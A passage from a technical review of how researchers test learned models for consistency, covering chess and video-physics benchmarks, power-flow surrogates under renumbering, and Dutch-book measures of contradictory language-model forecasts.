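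Researchers have also looked for harder inputs. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained many models on chess games, then searched for sequences of legal moves that would make a model predict an illegal one. They conclude that the models' implicit world models are not sound, meaning that the models sometimes predict illegal moves. The benchmark *Chess-World-Model* (2026) tests whether a model can give the exact position after a sequence of moves. It includes games of random legal moves, where familiarity with human play helps little. Both tests can show that a model works only on familiar sequences, but not whether it has learned the wrong rules or lost track of the position.

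### What the tester must already know

None of these tests solves the oracle problem. Vafa and colleagues needed the street map to find two routes to the same intersection, and they could compute the true boundary only because they knew which turns were possible. The inductive bias probe also requires the tester to specify the states in advance. Testers can do this for a board game or a city, but nobody has a complete list of states for the scenes a video prediction model has to handle.

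The compression test requires the least knowledge from the tester, who only has to know that two histories are equivalent, not what may follow them. This makes it an invariance test that can work without a full automaton. In a seating puzzle, for example, reordering the statements doesn't change which arrangements are possible. The distinction test always requires the tester to know a continuation that is possible in one state and impossible in the other.

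A network's own activity might supply some of the missing knowledge. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes could accurately separate legal from illegal moves in an Othello model, but training these probes requires someone who knows the rules to label the moves. They also built a detector that needs no labels and measures only how far the network's activity shifts from one move to the next. It identified illegal moves better than chance, but not nearly well enough to replace the rules of the game.

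## Physical prediction models: impossible videos and renumbered power grids

Nobody can list every state of a filmed scene, but a tester can render the same scene twice and make something impossible happen in one version, such as a ball rolling through a brick. A video prediction model should make larger errors on the impossible version. The tester only needs to know which video is impossible, not how large either error should be.

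### Two videos, one of them impossible

The method comes from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied it to V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. V-JEPA's encoder turns frames into a representation, a set of numbers that describes their content, and its predictor estimates the representation of later frames from earlier ones. The model's "surprise" is its prediction error:

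surprise = distance between the predicted and the actual representation of the later frames.

The test program computes this for many overlapping stretches of the video and averages the results. V-JEPA gave the impossible video the higher score in 98% of the pairs from IntPhys, an older benchmark with simple scenes.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that disappear from view for longer. Its 1,416 videos, each about 10 seconds long, test four principles: hidden objects continue to exist, objects keep their shape, they move along continuous paths, and they can't pass through each other. The main set has 1,012 videos of 253 scenes.

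Each scene has four videos. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick, and the ball either changes course or continues straight. Each outcome is possible in one setting and impossible in the other. A model that always gave the higher score to a ball changing course would get one pair right and the other wrong, for an accuracy of 50%.

People judged 96% of the main videos correctly, one at a time. The newer model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), trained on internet-scale video, was right on only 57.5% of the pairs. That figure is the best from a range of settings, and Bordes and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of many noisy results raises the score. A model that guessed on 506 pairs would average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The best of 12 independent runs would average nearly 54%, so the benchmark's scores of 53.75% for two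 other video models are little evidence of skill.

IntPhys 2 was still difficult in 2026. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained probes on the internal activity of several video models to classify single videos as possible or impossible, and the probes were only about 55% to 68% accurate.

### The same pairs under four settings

In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran all 506 pairs in the main set on V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos 3 Nano, using four settings for each. They fixed the settings before the full run.

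Cosmos 3 Nano is a model from the chip company NVIDIA with 16 billion parameters. It can generate video, but as *Cosmos 3* (NVIDIA, 2026) explains, it can also answer in words, like an ordinary vision-language model. Huo and colleagues therefore scored it on two possible answers:

score = log P("Impossible") − log P("Possible").

If a word consists of several tokens, the pieces of text a model works with, the score uses the average of their log probabilities. The video with the higher score counts as the model's choice for the impossible one. Suppose the model gives "Impossible" a probability of 0.3 and "Possible" 0.6 for one video, and 0.4 and 0.5 for the other. The scores are −0.69 and −0.22, so the second video counts as the impossible one, even though "Possible" was the more likely answer for both.

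The four settings were 12, 24, 36 and 42 frames. For Cosmos, the setting was the number of frames taken at equal intervals from the whole video. For V-JEPA 2, it was the number of earlier frames available for a prediction. The table shows how many pairs each model got right under all four settings, under three, and so on.

| Settings with the right verdict | Cosmos 3 Nano | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
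| 4 | 175 | 190 |
| 3 | 111 | 38 |
| 2 (inconclusive) | 90 | 36 |
| 1 | 76 | 38 |
| 0 | 43 | 204 |
| Incomplete (tied scores) | 11 | 0 |

Huo and colleagues call a result decisive if at least three of the four settings agree. Their "modal accuracy", the share of decisive results in which the majority is right, was 70.6% for Cosmos and 48.5% for V-JEPA 2. In 263 (30%) of the two models' 875 decisive results, one setting disagreed with the other three. This happened in 46% of decisive results for Cosmos and 16% for V-JEPA 2, so the more accurate model was also less consistent. However, the two models are scored differently and a setting changes different things for each, so this comparison can't show which model's predictions are more stable.

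V-JEPA 2 gave the same verdict under all four settings for 394 of the 506 pairs, but about half of those verdicts were wrong. Four independent random guesses would all agree for only about 63 pairs, so something in the videos apparently affects the model's scores similarly at every setting without indicating which video is impossible. Comparing settings alone would not have revealed these consistent errors. Huo and colleagues could count them only because the benchmark labels the impossible video.

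### When a setting removes the evidence

A verdict can change with the setting even if the model has no defect. With 12 frames spread over 10 seconds, Cosmos gets a frame about every 0.9 seconds, so a brief violation can fall between two frames. With 42 frames, the gap is about 0.24 seconds. If the frames that show the violation are missing, the input gives no basis for preferring either video, and a wrong verdict is a false alarm.

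The settings also change V-JEPA 2's task. The test program uses stretches of 48 frames, so a context of 12 frames leaves 36 to predict and a context of 42 leaves only 6. Bordes and colleagues point out that with a long context, the first prediction may come after the impossible event. Their own test program therefore starts with a short context and lengthens it, so that the model predicts nearly every frame. But a short context may leave out the frames that showed an object before it disappeared.

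IntPhys 2 doesn't record when each violation becomes visible, so Huo and colleagues could not tell which settings had removed the evidence. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked the time and place of the violation in pairs from several benchmarks, then compared the prediction error there with the error over the whole video. They tested an early version of a V-JEPA model trained on recordings from cameras worn by young children. The whole-video score was right for 66 of 150 pairs, but in 19 of those the score at the violation was wrong. In another 24 pairs, only the score at the violation was right. The two scores therefore disagreed on 28.7% of the pairs.

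This model did no better than chance by either measure, and by the end of its training the two measures' results matched on about 89% of pairs. But a model can pass a paired test because of differences outside the region of the violation. Another V-JEPA model, trained on similar recordings, scored about 80% on tests of continuous motion when Xu and Cai used the whole video, but 54% when they used only that region.

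### A fault in the test program

Huo and colleagues found a mistake in their test program for V-JEPA 2 while checking the code by hand. The program averaged the prediction errors of all the stretches in a video, but it included zeros that served only as padding, which made the average too low. If both videos in a pair had the same share of padding, their scores would shrink by the same factor and the verdict would not change, but unequal shares can reverse it. Suppose the possible video has ten real errors of 0.50, while the impossible one has nine of 0.52 and one padding zero. The averages are 0.50 and 0.468, so the program wrongly picks the possible video as the impossible one.

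Repairing the fault raised modal accuracy from 48.3% to 48.5%, or from 227 to 228 correct pairs out of 470. It also moved 11 of the 506 pairs to a different row of the table above. Three went from right under every setting to wrong under every setting, and five went the other way. These changes almost canceled out in the accuracy score. Before the repair, the program had never crashed or produced a score that looked wrong.

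Huo and colleagues also examined an intended change. The official test program for V-JEPA 2 adds predictions from shorter contexts at the start of each video. When they turned this off, keeping the model and videos the same, modal accuracy rose by 2.6 points, to 51.1%, but the number of correct pairs fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose only because more pairs became inconclusive, reducing the number of decisive results from 470 to 442. The number of settings that gave the right answer fell for 114 pairs and rose for 100.

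A relation between outputs therefore tests the whole chain from the video file to the verdict, including the code that selects frames and averages errors. A developer who finds a violation has to check that code before attributing the fault to the model. Comparing results pair by pair shows where to look, but not what caused a change. Huo and colleagues designed this comparison after they knew about both changes, so they have not yet shown that it can find unknown faults.

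### Power grids with new numbers

For some physical predictions, a tester can prove that two inputs describe the same situation. Grid operators must decide how much each power plant should produce so that electricity is as cheap as possible and no line or plant exceeds its limits. Conventional programs are slow to solve this problem, called AC optimal power flow, so researchers train neural networks to predict the solution. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (Peng and Nair, 2026) tested such networks on different descriptions of the same grid.

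A grid's data file lists its buses, the nodes where lines, power plants and customers connect. Bus numbers are only labels, so renumbering the buses doesn't change the grid. If the new file lists the old buses in the order 3, 1, 2, the first predicted voltage belongs to old bus 3. After the tester puts the predictions back in the original order, they should match those for the original file.

The reference angle is just as arbitrary. In an alternating-current grid, the voltage at each bus rises and falls in a cycle, and its angle θ gives its position in that cycle. The power that enters the grid at bus i is

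P_i = V_i Σ_j V_j [G_ij cos(θ_i − θ_j) + B_ij sin(θ_i − θ_j)],

where V is the size of the voltage, and G and B describe the electrical connections. Only differences between angles appear in this formula, so the file sets one bus as the zero point. If three buses have angles of 0°, −5° and −8°, making the second bus the reference changes them to 5°, 0° and −3°. The differences stay the same, and so do all the power flows.

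Peng and Nair defined 13 relations of this kind, including splitting a generator into two halves and adding a customer that uses no power. To avoid false alarms, they solved samples of the original and changed problems with a conventional program. For nine of the relations, they required the two costs to agree within one part in a billion. They left out one combination of grid and relation because its costs differed by about seven parts in a billion.

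### How far the predictions moved

The team tested 17 systems. Two were trained models that anyone can download, GridSFM from Microsoft and LUMINA from Argonne National Laboratory. The other 15 were networks with random weights, which show whether a design guarantees a relation before any learning. Every system broke at least six of the 13 relations, including the one that moves the reference angle. A relation counted as broken if the average difference in any type of output exceeded 0.000001. With a tolerance 1,000 times as large, every system still broke at least four.

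The table shows the largest change in predictions for each of the two trained models, across five grids and all output types. Angles are in radians, and the other outputs are fractions of a standard value, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Change that should not matter | GridSFM | LUMINA |
|---|---|---|
| Renumber the buses | 0.279 | < 0.000001 |
| Reorder the rows in a table of connections | 0.780 | < 0.000001 |
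| Add a separate, unconnected grid | 0.680 | < 0.000001 |
| Move the reference angle | 0.438 | 0.182 |
| Swap the two ends of a line | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Add a device that does nothing | 0.104 | 0.023 |
| Split a device into two halves | 0.009 | 0.003 |

Two of the five grids are smaller than those GridSFM trained on, so its worst results may overstate the problem on grids it is meant for. Still, reordering rows changed the cost implied by GridSFM's predictions by a median of 23% of the true cost, and renumbering the buses changed it by 2%. None of these predictions fully satisfied the grid's equations and limits, so the percentages measure how unstable the predictions are, not money an operator would lose.

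Average accuracy on the usual files can hide this. In a separate experiment, Peng and Nair trained four kinds of model on a grid with 500 buses. LUMINA's average error was 0.018 on the original files but 0.036 on the changed ones. A plain graph network's average error rose only from 0.0130 to 0.0131. That network also broke relations, but the differences were small compared with its ordinary errors.

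Peng and Nair traced much of GridSFM's inconsistency to the code that prepares data for the network. This code chooses up to 64 landmark buses partly by their numbers, and another step contains an indexing bug. In one renumbered case, replacing the affected intermediate data with matching values nearly eliminated the difference. These problems are in the product itself, unlike the padding fault in the video study, so users get the errors too. Peng and Nair have not yet tested a repaired version.

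### Testing for a relation, training on it or building it in

Peng and Nair also tried using the relations in training to reduce violations. Half the time, they gave each model a changed version of a training example. The table compares this method with ordinary training, and its last column gives each model's median inconsistency as a multiple of the tolerance.

| Model | Error on original files | Error on changed files | Inconsistency |
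|---|---|---|---|
| Plain graph network | 0.0130 → 0.0135 | 0.0131 → 0.0135 | 852 → 595 |
| With spectral coordinates | 0.0998 → 0.0131 | 0.1021 → 0.0132 | 1,000 → 805 |
| With random-walk features | 0.0126 → 0.0125 | 0.0127 → 0.0126 | 883 → 563 |
| LUMINA | 0.0183 → 0.0189 | 0.0359 → 0.0209 | 4,630 → 1,260 |

Training on the relations made all four models more consistent, but their predictions still differed by hundreds of times the tolerance. LUMINA's error fell by 42% on changed files but rose by 3% on the original ones. Consistency got worse on some relations. For the model with random-walk features, the inconsistency after swapping the ends of a transformer rose by 21%.

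Most of the second model's apparent 87% improvement came from a mismatch between the training and test programs. The model represents each bus with coordinates calculated from the grid's layout using eigenvectors. An eigenvector multiplied by −1 is equally valid, and the software didn't fix the sign. The team trained the model with one routine for calculating eigenvectors and tested it with another. On a separate set of files, switching from the training routine to the test routine raised the ordinary model's error from 0.0125 to 0.0885, but hardly changed the error of the version trained on the relations. Training on the relations had made the model robust to the switch, but not much more accurate under the original routine.

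Building a relation into the network can remove the inconsistency completely. In a plain graph network, each bus adds up information from its neighbors, and a sum is the same in any order. Renumbering the buses therefore can't affect the predictions, apart from rounding, whatever the network has learned. This is why LUMINA passed the renumbering test even with random weights. But one added feature can break the guarantee. The plain network passed the test until Peng and Nair gave it the spectral coordinates.

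They suggest similar solutions for other relations, such as converting all angles to a common reference before the network receives them, or adding up the contributions of all devices at a bus. Each solution covers only the relation it was designed for, which designers have to know in advance. For video, nobody knows how to write most physical rules into a network this way, so training and testing remain the practical options.

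A built-in relation holds whether or not the model is accurate, as with Leela's color mirroring. The untrained networks often had smaller inconsistencies than the trained ones, probably because the untrained networks' outputs were nearly constant. In the training experiment, no prediction satisfied all of the grid's physical equations and operating limits, with or without training on the relations.

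## Language-model forecasts: contradictions measured as guaranteed betting profit

Probabilities also have to satisfy exact equations, and a tester can check whether they do before the outcome is known. For example, a language model's forecasts contradict each other if they give a party a 50% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of not winning it. Recent studies measure the size of such a contradiction as the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts.

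### The first tests

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 versions. They asked each question several times and used the median answer. The table shows how often each model's answers produced a "strong" violation, meaning a violation score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Relation | Example | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
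| Negation | The probabilities that women will and will not hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035 must sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question about banana exports must get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | The predicted men's 100-meter record must not get slower in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A if B) × P(B) must equal P(B if A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

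To find out how much of this was due to randomness, they repeated the paraphrase test but asked the same question four times. Randomness explained less than 20% of the strong violations.

The four rates are hard to compare because each relation had its own scoring formula. For negation, a score above 0.2 means the two probabilities add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of just over 0.04 counts as strong. This may partly explain GPT-4's apparent weakness on Bayes' rule.

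### Betting against a contradiction

Betting profit provides a common unit for measuring contradictions. Suppose a bookmaker buys and sells tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, each priced at the model's probability for that event. A bettor sells the bookmaker one ticket on each side of the election and collects $0.50 + $0.60 = $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor owes $1 and keeps $0.10, whoever wins. A set of bets that makes a profit in every possible outcome is called a Dutch book.

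*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) relies on a theorem, published by Bruno de Finetti in 1937, that the probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. If some probability distribution fits all the prices, every ticket costs exactly what it pays on average under that distribution. No combination of bets can then have an average profit above zero, so none can guarantee a profit. The converse is more useful for testing because it guarantees that any contradiction, even one spread over a dozen events, allows some Dutch book, which a computer can look for.

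At fixed prices, the bettor could repeat the bets forever, and every contradiction would yield an infinite profit. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore imagine a market whose prices move as people trade. A bettor who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p earns log p − log p₀ if the event happens, and log(1 − p) − log(1 − p₀) if it doesn't. The inconsistency score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. If a is the probability of an event and b the probability of its opposite, the score is

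−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the two roots are 0.447 and 0.548. Their sum is about 0.995, which gives a profit of about 0.01. To earn it, the bettor lowers the price of a win from 0.5 to 0.449 and the price of the opposite from 0.6 to 0.551, so that the two sum to 1. If the party wins, the bettor loses 0.106 on the first trade and gains 0.117 on the second. If it doesn't, the bettor gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second, so the profit is about 0.01 either way.

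The score stays small for small contradictions. Answers of 0.5 for an event and 0.51 for its opposite yield only about 0.0001, so ordinary variation between runs adds little. A gap of the same size scores higher when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, just like 0.5 and 0.6, but they yield more, about 0.057. They imply that the chance of the opposite event is either 11% or 1%, a much bigger disagreement than between 50% and 60%.

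Paleka and colleagues count a contradiction as a violation if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01. Their second measure counts a contradiction only if an imaginary forecaster that estimates each probability from 400 random trials would rarely produce one as large by chance.

### Ten rules and how the questions were made

They tested ten rules. In the table, "B if A" means that B happens given that A does.

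| Rule | What the probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) when A implies B |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| And | P(A and B) is no larger than P(A) or P(B), and no smaller than P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Or | P(A or B) is no smaller than P(A) or P(B), and no larger than P(A) + P(B) |
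| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

The team took 242 starting questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold and had a language model write another 1,000 from news articles. All the questions were about events in mid-2024, after the tested models' training data ended, so the team could also check the forecasts against what happened.

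GPT-4o then wrote the related questions, such as ones about the opposite of an event or a combination of two events. Random combinations would have produced strange questions, such as whether SpaceX will reach a certain value if Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows by 40%. A language model therefore rated 2,000 possible combinations by how sensible they were, and the team kept the best 200 for each rule. Another check rejected sets whose questions were not related as intended, for example when the conditions for the second question were not the exact opposite of those for the first. Any faulty set that remained could make consistent forecasts appear contradictory.

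Each model answered every question separately, without seeing the related ones. Most models answered 5,000 sets, or 500 per rule.

### Which contradictions go with poor forecasts

Paleka and colleagues compared the contradictions with the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

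The next table shows how often o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, broke each rule. It also shows the correlation between average betting profit and the Brier score across all forecasters. A positive correlation means forecasters with larger contradictions were less accurate.

| Rule | o1-mini violations, website questions | o1-mini violations, news questions | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
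|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

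o1-mini failed more than half the time even on negation and paraphrase, the simplest rules. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, failed less often on both with the news questions (43% and 27%) but more often on the conditional rule (88%). Paleka and colleagues did not measure how much each model's answers to the same question vary, so some of these failures may come from ordinary variation between runs.

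The correlations are based on at most 14 forecasters, several of which are the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. With 14 independent forecasters, a correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level only if its absolute value exceeds about 0.53. The −0.36 for negation is therefore not evidence that models that contradict themselves forecast better. The 0.92 for the conditional rule is the highest of 20 values, so chance probably inflated it, but the correlation for the same rule was also 0.71 on the other set of questions.

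Hedging may explain why some rules are more informative than others. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that always answers 50% passes negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. It also passes four other rules, and fails only the but rule and the two conditional rules. For example, one conditional rule requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of "A and B", but this forecaster's answers give 0.25 for the product and 0.5 for "A and B". The three rules it fails have the highest correlations on the news questions. Answers that stay close to 50% regardless of the question violate these rules and also get poor Brier scores. The website questions fit this explanation less well, because the but rule has a correlation of only 0.20 there.

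Consistency may correlate with forecast accuracy simply because better models are better at everything. The error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The betting profit over all ten rules correlated only slightly more strongly, at 0.62 and 0.49. The second measure had higher correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66. Questions with exactly known probabilities allow a more direct comparison of consistency and accuracy.

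A consistency score can be calculated as soon as the forecasts are made. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 sets of questions about events up to 2028, for which nobody can calculate a Brier score yet.

### A forecaster patched to be consistent

The bettor's final prices form a coherent forecast. In the election example, the probability of a win in that forecast is 0.449. Paleka and colleagues used this to build ArbitrageForecaster, a program that works on top of an existing model. For each question, it generates related questions, collects the model's answers, and returns the bettor's corrected probability.

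One round of correction does not remove every contradiction. Suppose the model gives 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a paraphrase, and 0.7 for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program corrects the first answer to about 0.55 and the second to about 0.65, which still differ. Further rounds bring them closer but multiply the cost. With all ten rules and GPT-4o-mini, the team estimated that each question would cost about $0.02 for one round and $2,500 for four.

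They therefore patched GPT-4o-mini with only a few rules. The table shows the results on the news questions after four rounds, or, for expected evidence, after four corrections in a row.

| Rule used for the patch | Negation violations | Paraphrase violations | Conditional violations | Average profit, all rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 27% | 88% | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 9% | 17% | 96% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
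| Paraphrase | 44% | 3% | 95% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 6% | 2% | 98% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 53% | 18% | 87% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The negation patch reduced contradictions on the negation rule, but it increased the average contradiction over all ten rules by about half and made the forecasts less accurate. The paraphrase and expected-evidence patches slightly improved the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues conclude that patching does not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other rules.

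For both negation and paraphrase, the correction averages the model's answers in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Averaging helps if the errors in those answers are independent and similar in size. If a model handles negated questions worse than ordinary ones, the average includes those worse answers, which might explain why the negation correction did harm.

A similar average did slightly better with newer models. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) asked five models for the probabilities of both "yes" and "no" on 100 events from the prediction market Kalshi. They then averaged the "yes" probability with one minus the "no" probability. The Brier score improved by 0.002 to 0.008 for four models and got worse by 0.007 for the fifth, all within the statistical uncertainty of about 0.01.

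### All the contradictions in a set of events

Checking a few questions at a time can miss a contradiction. Suppose a model gives each of three rival candidates a 40% chance of winning. Any two of these probabilities sum to 80%, which is possible, but all three sum to 120%. Andrews and Sarkar therefore look for the best Dutch book against a whole set of events at once.

The events concern a stock's next-day return, z, measured in standard deviations of its past 60 daily returns. z falls into one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or above 1. Combining these ranges gives 14 events, such as "z is between −1 and 1", excluding the impossible and certain events.

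Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ the number of $1 tickets the bettor buys on it, with negative numbers for tickets sold. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens when the return falls in range j, and 0 otherwise. The bettor's profit in range j is then

Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

The bettor maximizes the smallest of the four possible profits while holding at most one ticket in total (Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1). This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that a computer can solve exactly.

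The resulting profit also measures how far the stated probabilities are from being coherent, because it equals the smallest ε for which some coherent forecast lies within ε of every stated probability. We can show this by adding an opponent who picks a probability distribution over the four ranges to keep the bettor's average profit low. The profit is the same whichever of them chooses first, by the minimax theorem. If the opponent chooses first, the bettor does best by betting everything on the event where the opponent's probability differs most from the model's, and the average profit equals that difference. The opponent therefore picks the distribution that makes the largest difference as small as possible, and that difference is ε.

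In one case, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave these probabilities:

- z between −1 and 0: 0.4000
- z between 0 and 1: 0.3833
- z between −1 and 1: 0.8167

The first two probabilities sum to 0.7833, 0.0334 less than the third. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two events and sells a third of a ticket on the last. The payouts always cancel, leaving a profit of 0.0334/3, or about 0.0111. The nearest coherent forecast raises the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowers the third by the same amount, giving 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056. Since the true probabilities must be coherent, at least one of the model's numbers is off by 0.0111 or more.

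The prompt listed 60 past returns, and the three numbers equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The model probably counted how many returns fell in each range and made a mistake, because 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49. If so, the contradiction comes from poor counting rather than from conflicting views about the stock.

Profits in this study are not comparable with those of Paleka and colleagues. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6, the profit is about 0.01 on their scale but 0.05 on the scale used here.

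### Fifteen models on the same stocks

Andrews and Sarkar used 100 combinations of stock and date from August to December 2025, and asked about each event in a separate session. The guaranteed profit from betting against GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts averaged 0.0021. It was at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 0.01 in six. Rounding to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005. Randomness explains little of this profit, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs.

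GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, which included versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT from 2026. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average profit of 0.1994, about 100 times that of GPT-OSS-120B. This means that, on average, at least one of Mistral's 14 probabilities had to be wrong by about 20 percentage points. The models' Brier scores varied much less, from 0.1966 to 0.2157.

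Despite the difference in spread, betting profit and the Brier score ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Betting profit showed a statistically significant difference for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 for the Brier score. However, a clear difference in coherence may correspond to a very small difference in accuracy. Some of the models may have seen the stock returns in training, which would improve their Brier scores. The ranking comes from a single forecasting task, so it may not hold for questions about elections or wars.

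Harder sets of events led to more contradictions. For example, adding questions about two stocks together, such as whether both would fall sharply, raised the average guaranteed profit from GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts by 0.0024. Part of such an increase is automatic, because adding events to a set can never lower the profit. So in another experiment, Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of events fixed and changed only how closely the events were related. Sets of more closely related events still had higher profits, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

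### Irrelevant remarks

Andrews and Sarkar also added short personal notes to the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. Most of the seven notes, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%, significantly increased incoherence. The two notes with the largest effects raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. One expressed optimism about the stock, and in the other the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but guessed a probability of around 70%.

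A contradiction that follows the user's guess of 70% is weaker evidence of a fault than one that follows the mention of coffee or the phone battery. A forecaster could sensibly give the guess a little weight, but has no such reason to respond to the phone battery. Because the same note accompanied every question, the user guessed 70% for an event in one session and 70% for its opposite in another. A forecaster that gave weight to both guesses would contradict itself across sessions, even if each response was sensible.

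Relevant information could also increase incoherence. Naming the company increased it slightly, and adding a news headline increased it a lot. Telling the model how many past returns fell in each range reduced incoherence, but instructing the model to count them itself increased incoherence. Both of these results are consistent with many of the model's contradictions starting with counting errors.

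### Asking separately or together

When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in a single prompt, the contradictions almost disappeared, and the remaining profit was about what rounding would produce. Asking about an event together with its opposite also reduced contradictions, but pairing it with an event that merely overlapped with it or excluded it increased them. The improvement therefore seems to depend on the prompt including the events that the answer has to agree with.

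Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar with GPT-4 when they instructed it to write out the opposite of each question and then answer both. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule did not change significantly.

This probably explains why Yang and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion. They describe the logical consistency of most models as "already reliable and largely mature", based on Prophet Arena, their benchmark of live questions from Kalshi. They ran two checks on 21 model versions. For exclusive outcomes, such as the possible winners of a basketball championship, they checked whether the probabilities summed to 1 within a small tolerance. The models passed in 99.3% to 99.6% of cases. For nested outcomes, they checked that the narrower outcome was never rated more likely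 than the broader one. For example, Bitcoin can't be more likely to exceed $220,000 than to exceed $200,000. Scores on this second check ranged from 90.1% for Grok-3-Mini to 99.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort.

In Prophet Arena, a model receives all of an event's outcomes in one prompt and gives all the probabilities in one reply, so it can make the probabilities consistent with each other. The prompt also contains the current market price of each outcome. Traders have a financial reason to remove contradictions from these prices, so a model that stays close to the prices will be mostly consistent without working out how the outcomes are related. The nested test is also lenient because it checks only the order of two probabilities, not their sizes.

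The closest comparison is the consequence rule, where o1-mini failed in 18% to 27% of cases when it answered each question separately. But the models, questions and scoring all differed, so comparing the studies can't establish how much each difference contributed to the gap. The experiment with GPT-OSS-120B is stronger evidence for the effect of asking questions together because it kept the model and events the same, though it covered only one model and one kind of question. Measuring the influence of the market prices would require asking Prophet Arena's questions both together and in separate sessions, with and without the prices in each case.

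Which result matters more depends on how people use the forecasts. An analyst who needs probabilities for every candidate in an election can request them all at once and will probably get numbers that add up to 100%. But most people ask a chatbot about one event at a time, and two users who ask opposite questions may both get the answer "probably yes."

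## Whether contradictory probabilities are wrong, and whether repair helps

The outcome of an event doesn't reveal its true probability, so it can't show which of two contradictory forecasts was wrong. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) therefore uses invented situations in which a program can calculate the exact probabilities. This makes it possible to measure a model's contradictions and its errors on the same questions.

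### Two routes to the same probability

In one of these situations, a newspaper called the Vigoum Gazette reports that a textile plant will not close. The model doesn't know whether the Gazette is careful or careless, but it can estimate this from the paper's track record. By the law of total probability,

P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes if careful) + P(careless) × P(closes if careless).

The correct values are 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

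The model answers five questions in separate sessions: how likely the plant is to close, how likely the Gazette is to be careful, how likely it is to be careless, and how likely the plant is to close in each case. Potash rebuilds the first probability from the other four and compares it with the model's direct answer. The difference in log-odds is the residual:

residual = log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)),

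where p is the direct answer and q the rebuilt one. If the model answers 0.40 directly and its other answers give 0.307, the residual is −0.405 + 0.814, or about 0.41. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is a gap of about 2.5 percentage points.

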